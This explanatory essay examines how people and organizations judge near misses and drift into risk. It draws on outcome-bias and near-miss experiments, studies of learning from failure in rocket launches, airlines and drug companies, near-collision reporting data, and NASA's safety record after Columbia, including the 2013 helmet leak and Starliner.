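All these calculations assume that someone will be left to record a failure. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, consider disasters that could wipe out humanity, such as a giant volcanic eruption. In one of their examples, an eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Only 1 in 11 of the worlds that still have people in them has had an eruption, so people who used that frequency to estimate the risk would get a number 5.5 times too low. For disasters that nobody could survive, they conclude that the historical record deserves no confidence. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this neglects part of the evidence. Worlds with frequent deadly eruptions seldom last long, so a long history of survival is evidence that eruptions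 are rare, and the two effects cancel out. Thomas has the better argument, because the factor of 5.5 comes from assuming the true risk, while real observers have to infer it from their history. But philosophers disagree about how people should reason from the fact that they exist, and Thomas's conclusion depends partly on that. The conclusion also doesn't apply when a researcher deliberately selects survivors. In Thomas's example, someone seeks out people aged 100 on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack.

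## Experiments on how people judge near misses

Bayes' rule gives the correct response to an anomaly that didn't end in disaster, once someone has supplied the probabilities. Experimenters study how people do respond by giving them identical facts and varying only the outcome, a comparison that accident inquiries lack.

### Judging a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 short medical cases and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision. The scale ran from 3, for a decision so clearly correct that the opposite would be inexcusable, to −3, for an inexcusable mistake. In one case, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from the operation.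 His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died.

The students knew the same odds as the physician, so they could learn nothing from the result about how well the physician had reasoned. Fixing the odds also separated outcome bias from the hindsight bias that Fischhoff had measured. Decisions that ended well still scored 0.70 points higher on average than identical decisions that ended badly. Students rated the success higher in 44 percent of the matched pairs and the failure higher in 9 percent. They gave equal ratings in the rest, and many said they had remembered and repeated their answer to the matching case.

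Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no, though all seven had shown the bias, and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated successes higher.

Students might have suspected that a real physician knew more than the description included. A later experiment ruled this out by asking 40 students to rate decisions about bets on a fair roulette wheel, on a scale from 30 to −30. A man who gave up a guaranteed $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300 scored 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Students also considered how a declined bet would have turned out, giving a man who kept the $200 a score of 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won.

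In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could copy their own earlier answer.

| Who decided | Result of the operation | Average rating, 1988 | Average rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Success | 0.85 | 1.81 |
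| Physician | Failure | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Patient | Success | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| Patient | Failure | 0.75 | 0.90 |

In the new study, the difference between success and failure was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician decided (95 percent confidence interval 0.94 to 1.26) and 0.77 when the patient did (0.62 to 0.93). The 1988 figures for the same case were 0.53 and 0.21, but they are hard to compare with the new ones because the design changed. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* lists this as the only replication and records it as successful.

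Unlike the 1988 students, the participants generally thought that the outcome should count. Their average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale, toward "definitely yes", and only 44 of them said that it should not count. Those 44 still showed the bias, by 0.64 standard deviations, but with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. The rest either took "decision" to include its result or disagreed with Baron and Hershey about what makes a decision good. The new study is therefore strong evidence that outcomes change ratings, but weaker evidence that people are breaking a rule they accept.

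Baron and Hershey thought that outcomes are sometimes relevant to judging a decision. A judge who does not know what the decision maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result, such as a space shuttle accident, as a first sign of a bad decision. Outcomes can also improve later decisions of the same kind. Someone who draws cards from an unfamiliar deck learns how many of them are red, but would learn nothing by drawing from an ordinary deck and replacing each card, because the proportion is already known. The main dispute about the experiments that followed is whether a near miss provides new information, like a card from the unfamiliar deck, or none, like a card from the ordinary one.

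### Near misses rated as successes

Dillon and Tinsley added a third ending, the near miss. Their participants read about the manager of an unmanned space mission that succeeded, failed, or survived only because of the way the spacecraft happened to face the sun. The manager made the same decisions each time, but the ratings were similar after the success and the near miss and significantly different after the failure.

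By Baron and Hershey's standard, all three managers deserved the same rating, so treating the near miss like the success was not a mistake. The bias lies in the difference between the ratings for the near miss and the failure, because only luck separated those outcomes. Dillon and Tinsley were more concerned that when nobody questions a manager whose mission survived by luck, neither the manager nor the organization learns from the decisions that endangered the mission.

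In the second set of studies, participants operated a simulated Mars rover, entering its operations day by day, and could look up estimates of damage to its wheels. In one experiment, everyone received the same failure data, but one group's briefing ended with an extra paragraph about near misses. Dillon and Tinsley also described payoffs to the students who took part, so some participants had a personal stake in the task.

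People with the near-miss information chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley attribute this to a difference between the risk people feel and the risk they calculate. Near-miss information lowered the felt risk without necessarily lowering the calculated risk, so people could feel safer than their own estimates warranted. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that felt risk comes from associations, so that a memory of things turning out well makes a hazard seem milder, while people work out probabilities by following rules.

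### Hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling

The same researchers next studied natural hazards, where people decide for themselves how much protection to buy. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people with information about a near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. In a second study, which varied the stated probability of damage, near-miss information still strongly affected whether people said they would evacuate before a hurricane.

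Experts judged near misses much as other people did. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters, like members of the public, chose less insurance after a near miss, and some participants chose none. NASA staff and contractors had rated a manager who avoided failure by luck much as students did.

The near misses in the earlier studies had encouraged the resilient reading, that a disaster did not happen. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, compared this with the vulnerable reading, that a disaster almost happened. The three settings were evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise during hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. Participants had different amounts of real experience with such hazards. In all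 three settings, people who took the resilient reading underestimated the danger and made riskier decisions, while the vulnerable reading counteracted this and encouraged precautions.

It is less certain that the vulnerable reading makes people more careful than no near miss at all. *Close encounters*, Dillon's summary of this research for people who work on disasters, compares the vulnerable group with the resilient group. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) included a group with no near-miss information. People who learned of a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than this group and than people who learned of a near miss with obvious signs of harm. These results would fit the idea that the vulnerable reading only cancels the false comfort of an escape.

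The 2015 study also tested whether a greater willingness to take risks or greater optimism explained the effect. People's general willingness to take risks was about the same whatever they had read. But those who read about a harmless escape felt more optimistic in general, and this optimism statistically accounted for some of the difference in precautions. This analysis cannot prove that optimism caused the choices, because the experimenters randomly assigned the near-miss information but not the optimism. Something else that the information changed could have produced both the optimism and the choices.

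### Whether lower fear is a rational update

A critic can reply that the participants were being sensible, because surviving an expected hazard is weak evidence of safety. People who bought less insurance after an escape may have been using it, while the others did not have it.

Dillon and Tinsley argue against this explanation because Bayes' rule works by changing a probability, and their participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The 2011 hurricane study supports them, because near-miss information still affected decisions when the researchers varied the stated probability. Tinsley and her colleagues therefore call the lower estimate of danger illegitimate.

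One escape should also change an estimate of risk less when more evidence already supports that estimate. Suppose an official estimate of a 30 percent chance of damage comes from 100 similar storms, 30 of which did damage. One more harmless storm lowers the estimate to 29.7 percent. If the estimate came from only ten storms, it would fall to 27.3 percent. Changes this small should alter the decisions only of people who were already close to undecided, so a large shift in choices would be hard to justify by the new evidence alone.

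But people can repeat a probability they have just read without believing that it applies to them. An official figure covers a whole area, whereas someone whose house has survived a storm has learned something about that house. In one of Dillon's examples of good fortune, a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, which gives the city no protection against the next hurricane. In another, however, a random pattern of trees saves a house from a mudslide. If the trees are still standing, they may stop the next mudslide too, so the owner has some reason to feel safer.

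Bayes' rule could also explain why the two readings of a near miss have opposite effects. It could not if both descriptions contained exactly the same facts, but Dillon writes that a near miss that highlights possible harm "adds information". Someone who learns how an event almost caused damage has learned about a way that damage can happen, and can reasonably take more care.

The Bayesian objection therefore applies somewhat to the hurricane scenarios and less to the case of the spacecraft that happened to face the sun. It would not apply to an experiment where participants knew the exact odds and could see that the odds never changed.

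### A roulette wheel with known odds

Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, ran such an experiment with 160 people at a laboratory in Essen, Germany. In each of 18 rounds, the computer spun a roulette wheel with 18 fields. If the wheel stopped on the one black field, anyone without insurance lost 18 units of the experiment's currency. The other fields cost nothing, so a fair price for insurance was one unit. A spin counted as a near loss if the wheel stopped on a field next to the black one, but this gave no information about the next spin. The researchers paid each person according to one randomly chosen round, at 0.80 euros per unit.

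Half the participants could buy insurance and half could sell it. One group named their prices in private. The computer then drew a price at random, and a buyer got the insurance if their stated maximum was at least that high. The stated figure could not change the price, so buyers had no reason to name anything except what the insurance was worth to them. A second group followed the same procedure but saw other people's figures after every round. A third group traded in a market where their own offers set the price.

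Near losses did not significantly change the prices people named in private. In the market, buyers offered 0.256 units more after a near loss, and the average offer across all groups was 2.219. Sellers asked for 0.141 more, but this difference could more easily be due to chance. Traders thus became slightly more cautious after near losses, whereas Dillon and Tinsley's participants had become bolder.

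Heinrich and colleagues suggest that the market traders were reacting to one another. A buyer who expects others to panic after a close call may offer more to get insurance, even without valuing it more than before. The evidence for this is incomplete. Buyers' offers rose significantly more in the market than among people who named prices in private, but not significantly more than among those who could see other people's figures, so seeing what others did may have been enough to raise offers.

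The experiment is also limited as a challenge to the earlier work. Only 16 buyers and 16 sellers named prices in private, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Heinrich and colleagues describe the earlier studies as hypothetical, although Dillon and Tinsley's rover task included payoffs for students. A wheel that stops next to the black field may also look like a loss that almost happened. That would make it a vulnerable near miss, for which Tinsley and colleagues would predict caution.

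Heinrich and colleagues cite another experiment with real money, in which people became more cautious when the wheel stopped just before the losing field and less cautious when it stopped just after. The odds were the same in both cases, so no rational update can explain the opposite reactions. In most of the near losses in Essen, the wheel happened to stop just before the losing field.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed too. Heinrich and colleagues mention field data from 1978 suggesting that people who escape flood damage let their insurance lapse. But Dillon describes a study of Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in 1996. Bertha missed South Carolina after people there had evacuated, and this unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about Fran. An unnecessary evacuation differs slightly from a near miss, because these people had gone to the trouble of taking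 the precaution.

### Messages that change the reading

Organizations may be able to influence how people judge near misses. Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014), in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, tested this in three studies with business students and with NASA managers and contractors. People examined near misses more critically when they received subtle cues meant to promote a sense of accountability, of the project's importance, or of caution about risk. BYU News's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports a similar pattern in NASA's records when the agency's leaders stressed safety and the importance of projects.

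These results are encouraging, but people can judge a case more harshly without getting better at recognizing luck. A cue that promotes caution might make them more critical of ordinary successes too. To count as a remedy, a message should widen the difference between how people judge near misses and how they judge sound decisions that went well. The effect would also have to outlast the experimental session, since people under production pressure have new reasons every day to treat a near miss as a success.

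Accountability could discourage reporting, because a manager who expects to be punished for every near miss may make sure that fewer people hear about them. In the experiments, the researchers described the near miss, so participants could not hide it. In a workplace, someone has to report it first, often the person who might be blamed. Patient Safety Learning's *Resilience vs. vulnerability* (2021) summarizes a study of radiation treatment for cancer, which found that staff do not process and report all near misses equally. According to the summary, psychological safety, a shared belief that it is safe to take risks such as speaking up, is an important influence on whether people report incidents.

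For natural hazards, the researchers recommend changing what people are told alongside the numbers. Dillon argues that people with the same facts about cost and probability will evaluate them differently depending on their own near misses. People who escaped unharmed may therefore need extra information about the harm that was possible. Newswise quotes a stronger recommendation, that people may need to be "explicitly taught to counteract their gut feelings". This would help only if those feelings are wrong, so teachers first need to know whether luck or a lasting protection prevented the harm.

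### From one person to an organization

These experiments support one part of the explanation of normalization. When people know that a hazard did no harm, they often judge the decisions behind it more favorably and take more risk afterwards, even if they also know that chance helped. Because the experimenters decided who received which information, neither hindsight nor the selection of famous accidents can explain the difference. Tinsley therefore argues that organizations sometimes fail to learn from near misses because of bad leadership, but that the failure also has more basic psychological causes.

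Most of the supporting studies come from Dillon, Tinsley and their co-workers, but Heinrich and colleagues cite a separate study of cyberattacks with similar results. The Essen experiment shows that the direction of the effect can change with the task.

The experiments also make luck much easier to recognize than it is at work, because the written scenario states that chance prevented the disaster. The engineers who found eroded O-rings had no such statement, and they had a calculation suggesting that the damage would stay within a limit. The experiments may therefore understate the problem, since people treat an escape as a success even when someone points out the luck. They may instead overstate it, because real engineers can ask for tests and argue with one another before they decide.

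A participant who reads about a near miss and makes a choice has no colleagues to persuade and no earlier approval to defend, unlike the engineers in Vaughan's account. An experiment closer to the engineers' situation would give teams a written safety limit, let them revise it over many rounds, and keep minutes of each decision. Some teams would see harmless anomalies and others would see none, and the researchers could check whether the teams that saw anomalies loosened the limit without new evidence.

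Dillon suggests a related study in which some members of a group have had resilient near misses and others vulnerable ones, to find out which interpretation the group adopts when they compare experiences. A similar disagreement arose the night before the Challenger launch, when Boisjoly and Mulloy drew opposite conclusions from the earlier flights. The resilient interpretation prevailed, but the managers who held it also had the authority to decide and a launch scheduled for the morning, so the case can't be used to determine how much psychology affected the decision.

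## Company and agency records of learning and complacency

Researchers have used records of rocket launches, drug companies, airlines and NASA missions to study whether organizations become more dangerous as their successes accumulate. Experiments can show that people take more risk after a near miss, but they can't answer this question about organizations. The records also include many successful operations, which accident inquiries mostly leave out.

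Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks*, considered three ways a success could affect the odds of succeeding again. It could leave them unchanged, as with a roll of dice. It could improve them, because people learn by doing the job. Or it could worsen them, because people who have succeeded come to believe they can trim the safety margin. Starbuck and Milliken thought the third possibility fitted NASA, and called the trimming "fine-tuning". A part that has never failed may look stronger than necessary, so someone makes it lighter or inspects it less often. In their account, the trimming continues until something serious fails.

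One organization's record can't easily distinguish these possibilities. Suppose an operation starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and after each success people cut enough precautions to raise the risk by a tenth. The chance that the first 24 operations all succeed would be 92 percent, compared with 98 percent if the risk stayed constant. But the risk on the 45th operation would be 6.6 percent, and a disaster by then would be slightly more likely than not.

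### Rasmussen's model

The Danish safety researcher Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained how people could reduce a safety margin without anyone deciding to. He pictured everyday work as movement within a space bounded by financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Managers push work away from financial failure by cutting costs, and workers move away from overload by finding easier methods. Both pressures lead toward the safety boundary. Workers also constantly vary their methods as conditions change, which gives them many chances to find easier ones.

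People would have more reason to stop short of the safety boundary if they could see it. But hazardous systems usually have several defenses, so breaching one has no immediate effect. How close one worker is to an accident then depends on what others have done to the remaining defenses. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had made the ship less stable, while time pressure and the layout of the harbors had changed how the crew docked. Different people made these decisions at different times, each trying to save money, and none of them could see the whole situation.

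Rasmussen expected wider safety margins to help less than designers hoped, because people would use up the extra room. Safety campaigns could counter cost pressure, but only while they continued. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practice coping near it. He argued that operating close to a known boundary might be safer than requiring a large margin that erodes unpredictably.

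The model explains why drift could happen, but not how fast or how often it does. Rasmussen supported it with court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England. Those cases can't show how many companies under similar pressure stayed within the boundary.

### Rocket launches

In *Failing to Learn* (2010), the management researchers Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied orbital launches, where failures are common enough to count and hard to hide. They reviewed more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They used logistic regression to estimate how an organization's past successes and failures changed the chance that its next launch would fail.

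Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports that after a year organizations kept 89 percent of the knowledge from a failure but only 34 percent of the knowledge from a success. "Knowledge" means the estimated effect of a past launch on later ones. If that effect faded at a constant rate, more than half of it would remain five years after a failure, but less than 1 percent five years after a success.

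Madsen and Desai found little significant learning from success but did not rule it out in other industries, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). This finding fits better with success leaving the odds of a later failure unchanged than with success raising them. The comparison may also overstate how much organizations learn from failure, because programs that kept failing may have shut down and dropped out of the data.

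A more serious problem is the method. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) tested the kind of regression that Madsen and Desai and several other researchers had used. Bennett and Snyder simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of failure regardless of earlier results, so there was nothing to learn. In the regression, past failures still appeared to make another failure less likely and past successes appeared to make one more likely, and both effects were statistically significant.

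The false result comes from using running totals. In a record of three successes, a failure, two successes and another failure, the total of past successes rises between failures while the total of past failures stays the same. Each stretch ends with a failure, so each failure comes when the total of successes is at its highest for that stretch. The regression therefore makes accumulated success look dangerous. But failures do not become more common over the record as a whole, so the regression offsets this false harm with a false benefit from past failures. Running totals also make the usual significance tests too lenient.

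Bennett and Snyder then applied the method to 41,704 liver transplants at 99 American centers, counting a death within a day as a failure. The centers appeared to learn from failure, but when the researchers assigned deaths at random, the apparent effect was twice as large. With a better method, based only on the result of the previous transplant, they found no sign of learning in about 111,600 operations. The average risk of death within a day was about 1.1 percent, and after such a death the next patient's risk was about 0.8 percentage points higher than otherwise. A temporary problem at a center could explain the increase.

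Bennett and Snyder did not reanalyze the launches, and they note that the controls in other studies may reduce the error. Learning is also hard to find in transplant centers, since the next operation came about nine days later on average, whereas NASA suspended shuttle flights after Columbia to investigate. The launch study is still weak evidence because its method could have produced much of the apparent learning from failure. A study that used the same method to show that success leads to complacency would be just as doubtful.

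### Drug companies and airlines

UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes a study in which Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler measured what 146 drug companies paid attention to. Of these companies, 48 had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. These changes faded over time, and the researchers concluded that companies alternate between learning and forgetting.

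The pattern is consistent with a disaster's effect wearing off, but the changes may have had other causes. Regulators may have demanded the extra tests, and a company that had just lost a product may have had less money to invent new ones. Testing could also have fallen because the company had answered the safety question. To show that forgetting was dangerous, researchers would need to connect the decline in testing to later errors.

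In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) analyzed US airlines from 1990 to 2007. They used a fixed-effects Poisson regression, a method for event counts that compares each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between airlines could not explain the results. Airlines became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that looked benign.

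*Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016) covers 64 airlines and gives examples of obvious and benign near misses. The obvious ones included fires on board and ice on the wings, which had caused accidents before. The benign ones included faulty cockpit displays, an incapacitated crew member, poor handling while a plane slowed down after landing, and false alarms.

Some of the apparent learning from accidents could be chance, since an airline's worst years tend to be followed by better ones. It is less easy to explain by chance why airlines improved after obvious near misses but not after less obvious ones. But airlines had already learned from earlier accidents to fear the obvious kind, so the improvement may reflect that earlier lesson more than new learning.

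The benign events may also have been mostly harmless, in which case airlines were right to change little. According to Madsen, crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of commercial flights, far too many for an airline to investigate in depth. Evidence that particular benign-looking events predict later accidents would better show that airlines are missing something.

*U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, from Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business, recounts an example from Madsen and colleagues. In March 2000 the pilots of a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 made a steep, fast approach to a fairly short runway in Burbank, California. Such landings had worked before, but this time the plane went through a metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. The researchers call it a clear case of normalization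 of deviance. It shows that a familiar way of landing can be dangerous, but they picked it because it ended badly.

### What a change in the number of reports means

Many studies of complacency rely on reports of near misses, so their counts depend on both how many near misses happen and what share people report. If 100 happen one year and people report half, the count is 50. If 80 happen the next year and people report three quarters, the count rises to 60 even though there was less danger.

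Reports of near collisions in American airspace show how large this effect can be. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) explains that many near collisions went unreported before 1968 because the people involved feared punishment. The agency therefore promised not to punish anyone involved in a reported near collision. McKenzie and Shughart's *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety* gives an average of 1,620 reports a year from 1968 to 1971, while the promise was in force, and 231 in 1972, after it expired. The drop almost certainly reflects less reporting rather than a sevenfold improvement in safety within a year.

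In the early 1980s the FAA treated a drop in near-collision reports as evidence of safety, when many reports were missing from its database. The government had fired about three quarters of the country's air traffic controllers after a strike in 1981. The FAA then repeatedly cited the falling reports as a sign that flying was at least as safe as before, according to *Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987), written for Congress. A consumer group obtained the original field reports for three of the agency's nine regions and found many that had never reached the database. The FAA raised its count of near collisions from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984, and acknowledged that near collisions had been rising since the strike.

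Even the corrected figures were a poor measure of danger. The FAA accepted any report from a pilot who believed there had been a near collision, however far apart the planes were. Moore notes that reports kept rising in 1985, yet that year's 24 midair collisions were the second-lowest total in 20 years. More serious cases are easier to interpret. Reports of commercial planes passing within 100 feet of another aircraft rose from 36 in 1985 to 48 in 1986. The increase worried the NTSB because controllers should have been keeping most of those planes apart.

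*Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, by Dillon, Tinsley, Madsen and Rogers, uses anomaly reports from NASA's unmanned missions, which BYU News dates from 1989 to 2010. People reported near misses at a higher rate when a mission had higher stakes and when NASA had a stronger safety climate, meaning that its leaders gave safety more weight relative to other goals. Each factor changed the effect of the other.

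An emphasis on safety is unlikely to create more faults, so the extra reports under a strong safety climate probably came from people noticing or recording more. The result for high-stakes missions is harder to interpret, because they may be more complex and have more faults. The researchers' laboratory experiments help separate increased noticing or recording from an increase in faults, because the participants judged events that the experimenters had written.

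Near-miss reporting on NASA's unmanned missions was low when Columbia launched. This fits the idea that people had stopped noticing warnings, although Columbia was a crewed mission. The data begin three years after Challenger, so they can't show whether reports also fell before that accident. Sedlar and colleagues mention in their review that shuttle anomaly reports fell before both accidents, but that could reflect successful repairs rather than missed warnings, and two accidents are too few to establish a pattern.

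Automatic detection doesn't depend on people being willing to report near misses, but someone still has to interpret the count. Madsen and colleagues cite a month of surveillance data from four airports. The system recorded every time two aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision, and no aircraft collided.

| Airport | Near collisions | Aircraft interactions | Near collisions per 100,000 interactions |
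|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, New York | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| Minneapolis-St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had the most near collisions but not the highest rate. Memphis had five, but would have had about one at the combined rate of the other three airports. Madsen and colleagues ask whether Atlanta's count is a sign of danger or of skill in moving aircraft close together. A month without collisions can't settle that, because even if all 40 near collisions carried the same risk, the absence of a collision rules out only a risk above about 7 percent per near collision.

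### Why flying kept getting safer

Deaths are a better measure than near misses because airlines can't easily leave them out of the record. McKenzie and Shughart report that the death rate in American commercial aviation had been falling since the industry's earliest years. On scheduled domestic flights, it fell from 1.19 deaths per billion passenger-miles in 1972–78 to 0.48 in 1979–86, while annual passenger-miles more than doubled from 1972 to 1986. If success inevitably made organizations careless enough to become more dangerous, an industry with so many successful flights should have become deadlier. The falling death rate is the best evidence that complacency is not inevitable, or at least that other forces can outweigh it.

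Those forces may have included better aircraft and equipment, which can increase the safety margin faster than people reduce it. Airlines also learn from one another's accidents, so the industry never learned from success alone. The falling death rate is therefore compatible with some drift inside individual airlines.

The deregulation of American airlines in 1978 partly tested Rasmussen's idea about cost pressure, because it let airlines compete on fares. McKenzie and Shughart expected deaths to increase. They analyzed 1972 to 1986, adjusting for traffic, the numbers of controllers and inspectors, and the long-term trend, and found no significant effect. But 15 annual totals, ranging from 7 deaths to 460, are too few and too erratic to rule out a moderate effect. The government also kept its safety rules, which limited how far airlines could cut costs.

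Aviation also collects warnings through confidential reports that pilots, controllers and mechanics send to NASA, which has no power to punish them. General Aviation News (2012) reports that the FAA's administrator added immunity because people would not describe their mistakes if the agency then prosecuted them. According to Dyer in Aviation Consumer, someone who reports an accidental, noncriminal violation within ten days can avoid a penalty, but only once every five years. This protection encourages reports from people who think they may have broken a rule, so the reports are more useful for identifying kinds of danger than for measuring how common they are.

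The NTSB also requires airlines and other operators to report certain alerts from collision-warning equipment, so these reports don't depend on anyone admitting a mistake. The Flight Safety Foundation describes early signs that investigating individual cases reduced risks quickly, though sometimes only in one place, while analysis of large shared databases could take years to produce system-wide improvements. Someone still has to look for the right pattern in the data, which the FAA failed to do before the 2025 collision near Washington.

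## NASA after Columbia as a test of reform

The Columbia investigators gave NASA a detailed account of how it had come to accept foam damage, and NASA rebuilt its safety system in response. Its record since 2003 is therefore a test, though an imperfect one, of whether an organization that knows about normalization of deviance can prevent it. The test has no comparison group, and NASA also changed in other ways, retiring the shuttle in 2011 and later buying crew flights from companies. But there are detailed records of the later episodes, and both sides of a dispute over the Orion capsule's heat shield made predictions before anyone knew the outcome.

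### What the Board asked for

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the next flight. Shuttle managers had been the ones to decide whether a foam loss was an anomaly. The Board wanted an independent technical authority, made up of engineers with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to make that decision and to control the technical requirements and every waiver. Because managers had declined to get pictures of Columbia's wing, the Board asked NASA to routinely obtain images of each shuttle in orbit. It also asked for a way to inspect and repair the heat protection in space.

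NASA gave the technical authority to its chief engineer, who appointed specialists to exercise it. In 2006 NASA began running the authority through the directors of its field centers, which left the authority less separate from the projects than the Board had wanted. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which opened in 2003, does independent tests and analyses for projects across the agency. Shuttle crews began scanning the wings with sensors on a 50-foot boom, and astronauts on the space station photographed each shuttle's underside before it docked. In 2007 NASA added a formal dissent process to its project rules, letting people take a technical disagreement up the management chain as far as the administrator.

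An outside task group led by two former astronauts, Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, judged in 2005 that NASA had fully met 12 of the 15 conditions for flying again. It found that NASA had not stopped the tank from shedding dangerous debris, toughened the orbiter enough, or developed a proven way to repair serious damage in orbit. In a harsher additional statement, seven members criticized NASA's leaders and argued that launch dates had again influenced its engineering decisions.

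The next flight, in July 2005, showed that the foam problem remained. Camarda (2026), a member of the crew, writes in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that the crew had asked NASA to remove a large foam ramp from the tank. A computer simulation had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the ramp would cause a disaster. Foam from the ramp came off during the launch and nearly hit a wing. NASA had kept flying after the foam loss of October 2002, but this time it stopped flights for almost a year and removed the ramp.

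Before the July 2006 flight, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against launching because of some smaller foam ramps. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. According to Camarda, simulations had put the risk from these ramps at about 1 in 100, and foam from them just missed a wing. The objections had at least reached the person making the decision, unlike those of Thiokol's engineers in 1986. NASA flew 22 shuttle missions after Columbia without losing another crew, but that is too few to show how much the risk had fallen.

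### Water in a helmet

On July 16, 2013, the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano was working outside the space station when he felt water at the back of his head. Flight controllers took about 23 minutes to end the spacewalk. By the time he was back inside, more than a liter of water had leaked into his helmet and covered his eyes, ears and nose, putting him at risk of drowning.

The crew had found water in the same helmet after a spacewalk a week earlier. They and the controllers thought a drink bag had leaked, and nobody investigated further. Contamination had actually blocked small holes in the part of the suit that separates water from air, and cooling water had entered the air supply. NASA's mishap board concluded that a proper investigation of the first leak would have prevented the second.

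The board found that NASA had "normalized" small amounts of water in the helmet, and that people on the program commonly believed that drink bags leaked. Managers wanted the crew to spend as much time as possible on research, and controllers were reluctant to open a formal anomaly report because the process took so much work. Ten years after Columbia, people had again explained away a warning without checking the explanation. The engineers Vaughan studied had reviewed the O-ring damage at length, but here nobody held a review, partly because of the work it would take. A reform that adds paperwork for every anomaly can therefore discourage people from reporting anomalies.

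NASA later put absorbent pads and a breathing tube in the helmets. In March 2022, an astronaut came in from a spacewalk with a thin film of water in his helmet, and NASA suspended routine spacewalks for about seven months. There was far less water than in 2013, so the suspension is good evidence that the agency had stopped treating such leaks as normal.

### Starliner

Boeing built the Starliner capsule under a NASA contract to carry astronauts to the space station. Its first test flight, in 2019, had no crew and never reached the station. A coding error made it fire its thrusters at the wrong time and use too much fuel, as Aerospace America recounts. NASA and Boeing set up a review of two software errors and a loss of communication. Stuck valves prevented a launch in 2021. The capsule reached the station without a crew in 2022, but three thrusters failed during the mission.

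The next flight, in June 2024, carried astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. As they approached the station, five thrusters shut down and the capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement, according to the findings listed by SpaceQ. They docked, but the capsule's planned stay of 8 to 14 days grew to 93 while engineers studied the flight data and tested thrusters on the ground. NASA brought the capsule back empty in September 2024, and the two astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

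Starliner landed safely without its crew, but this doesn't show that NASA was too cautious, since one safe landing is compatible with a substantial risk. NASA decided against a crewed return without waiting for someone to prove that the thrusters would fail, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch it had expected engineers to prove that launching was unsafe. The decision was easier, however, because SpaceX could bring the astronauts home.

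NASA had been much less careful about the warnings before the crewed flight. Jared Isaacman, who became its administrator in December 2025, said that the earlier investigations "often stopped short of the proximate or the direct cause" and sometimes accepted a problem as "an unexplained anomaly". This is closer to how NASA treated foam than to how it treated the O-rings, for which Thiokol had at least calculated a limit.

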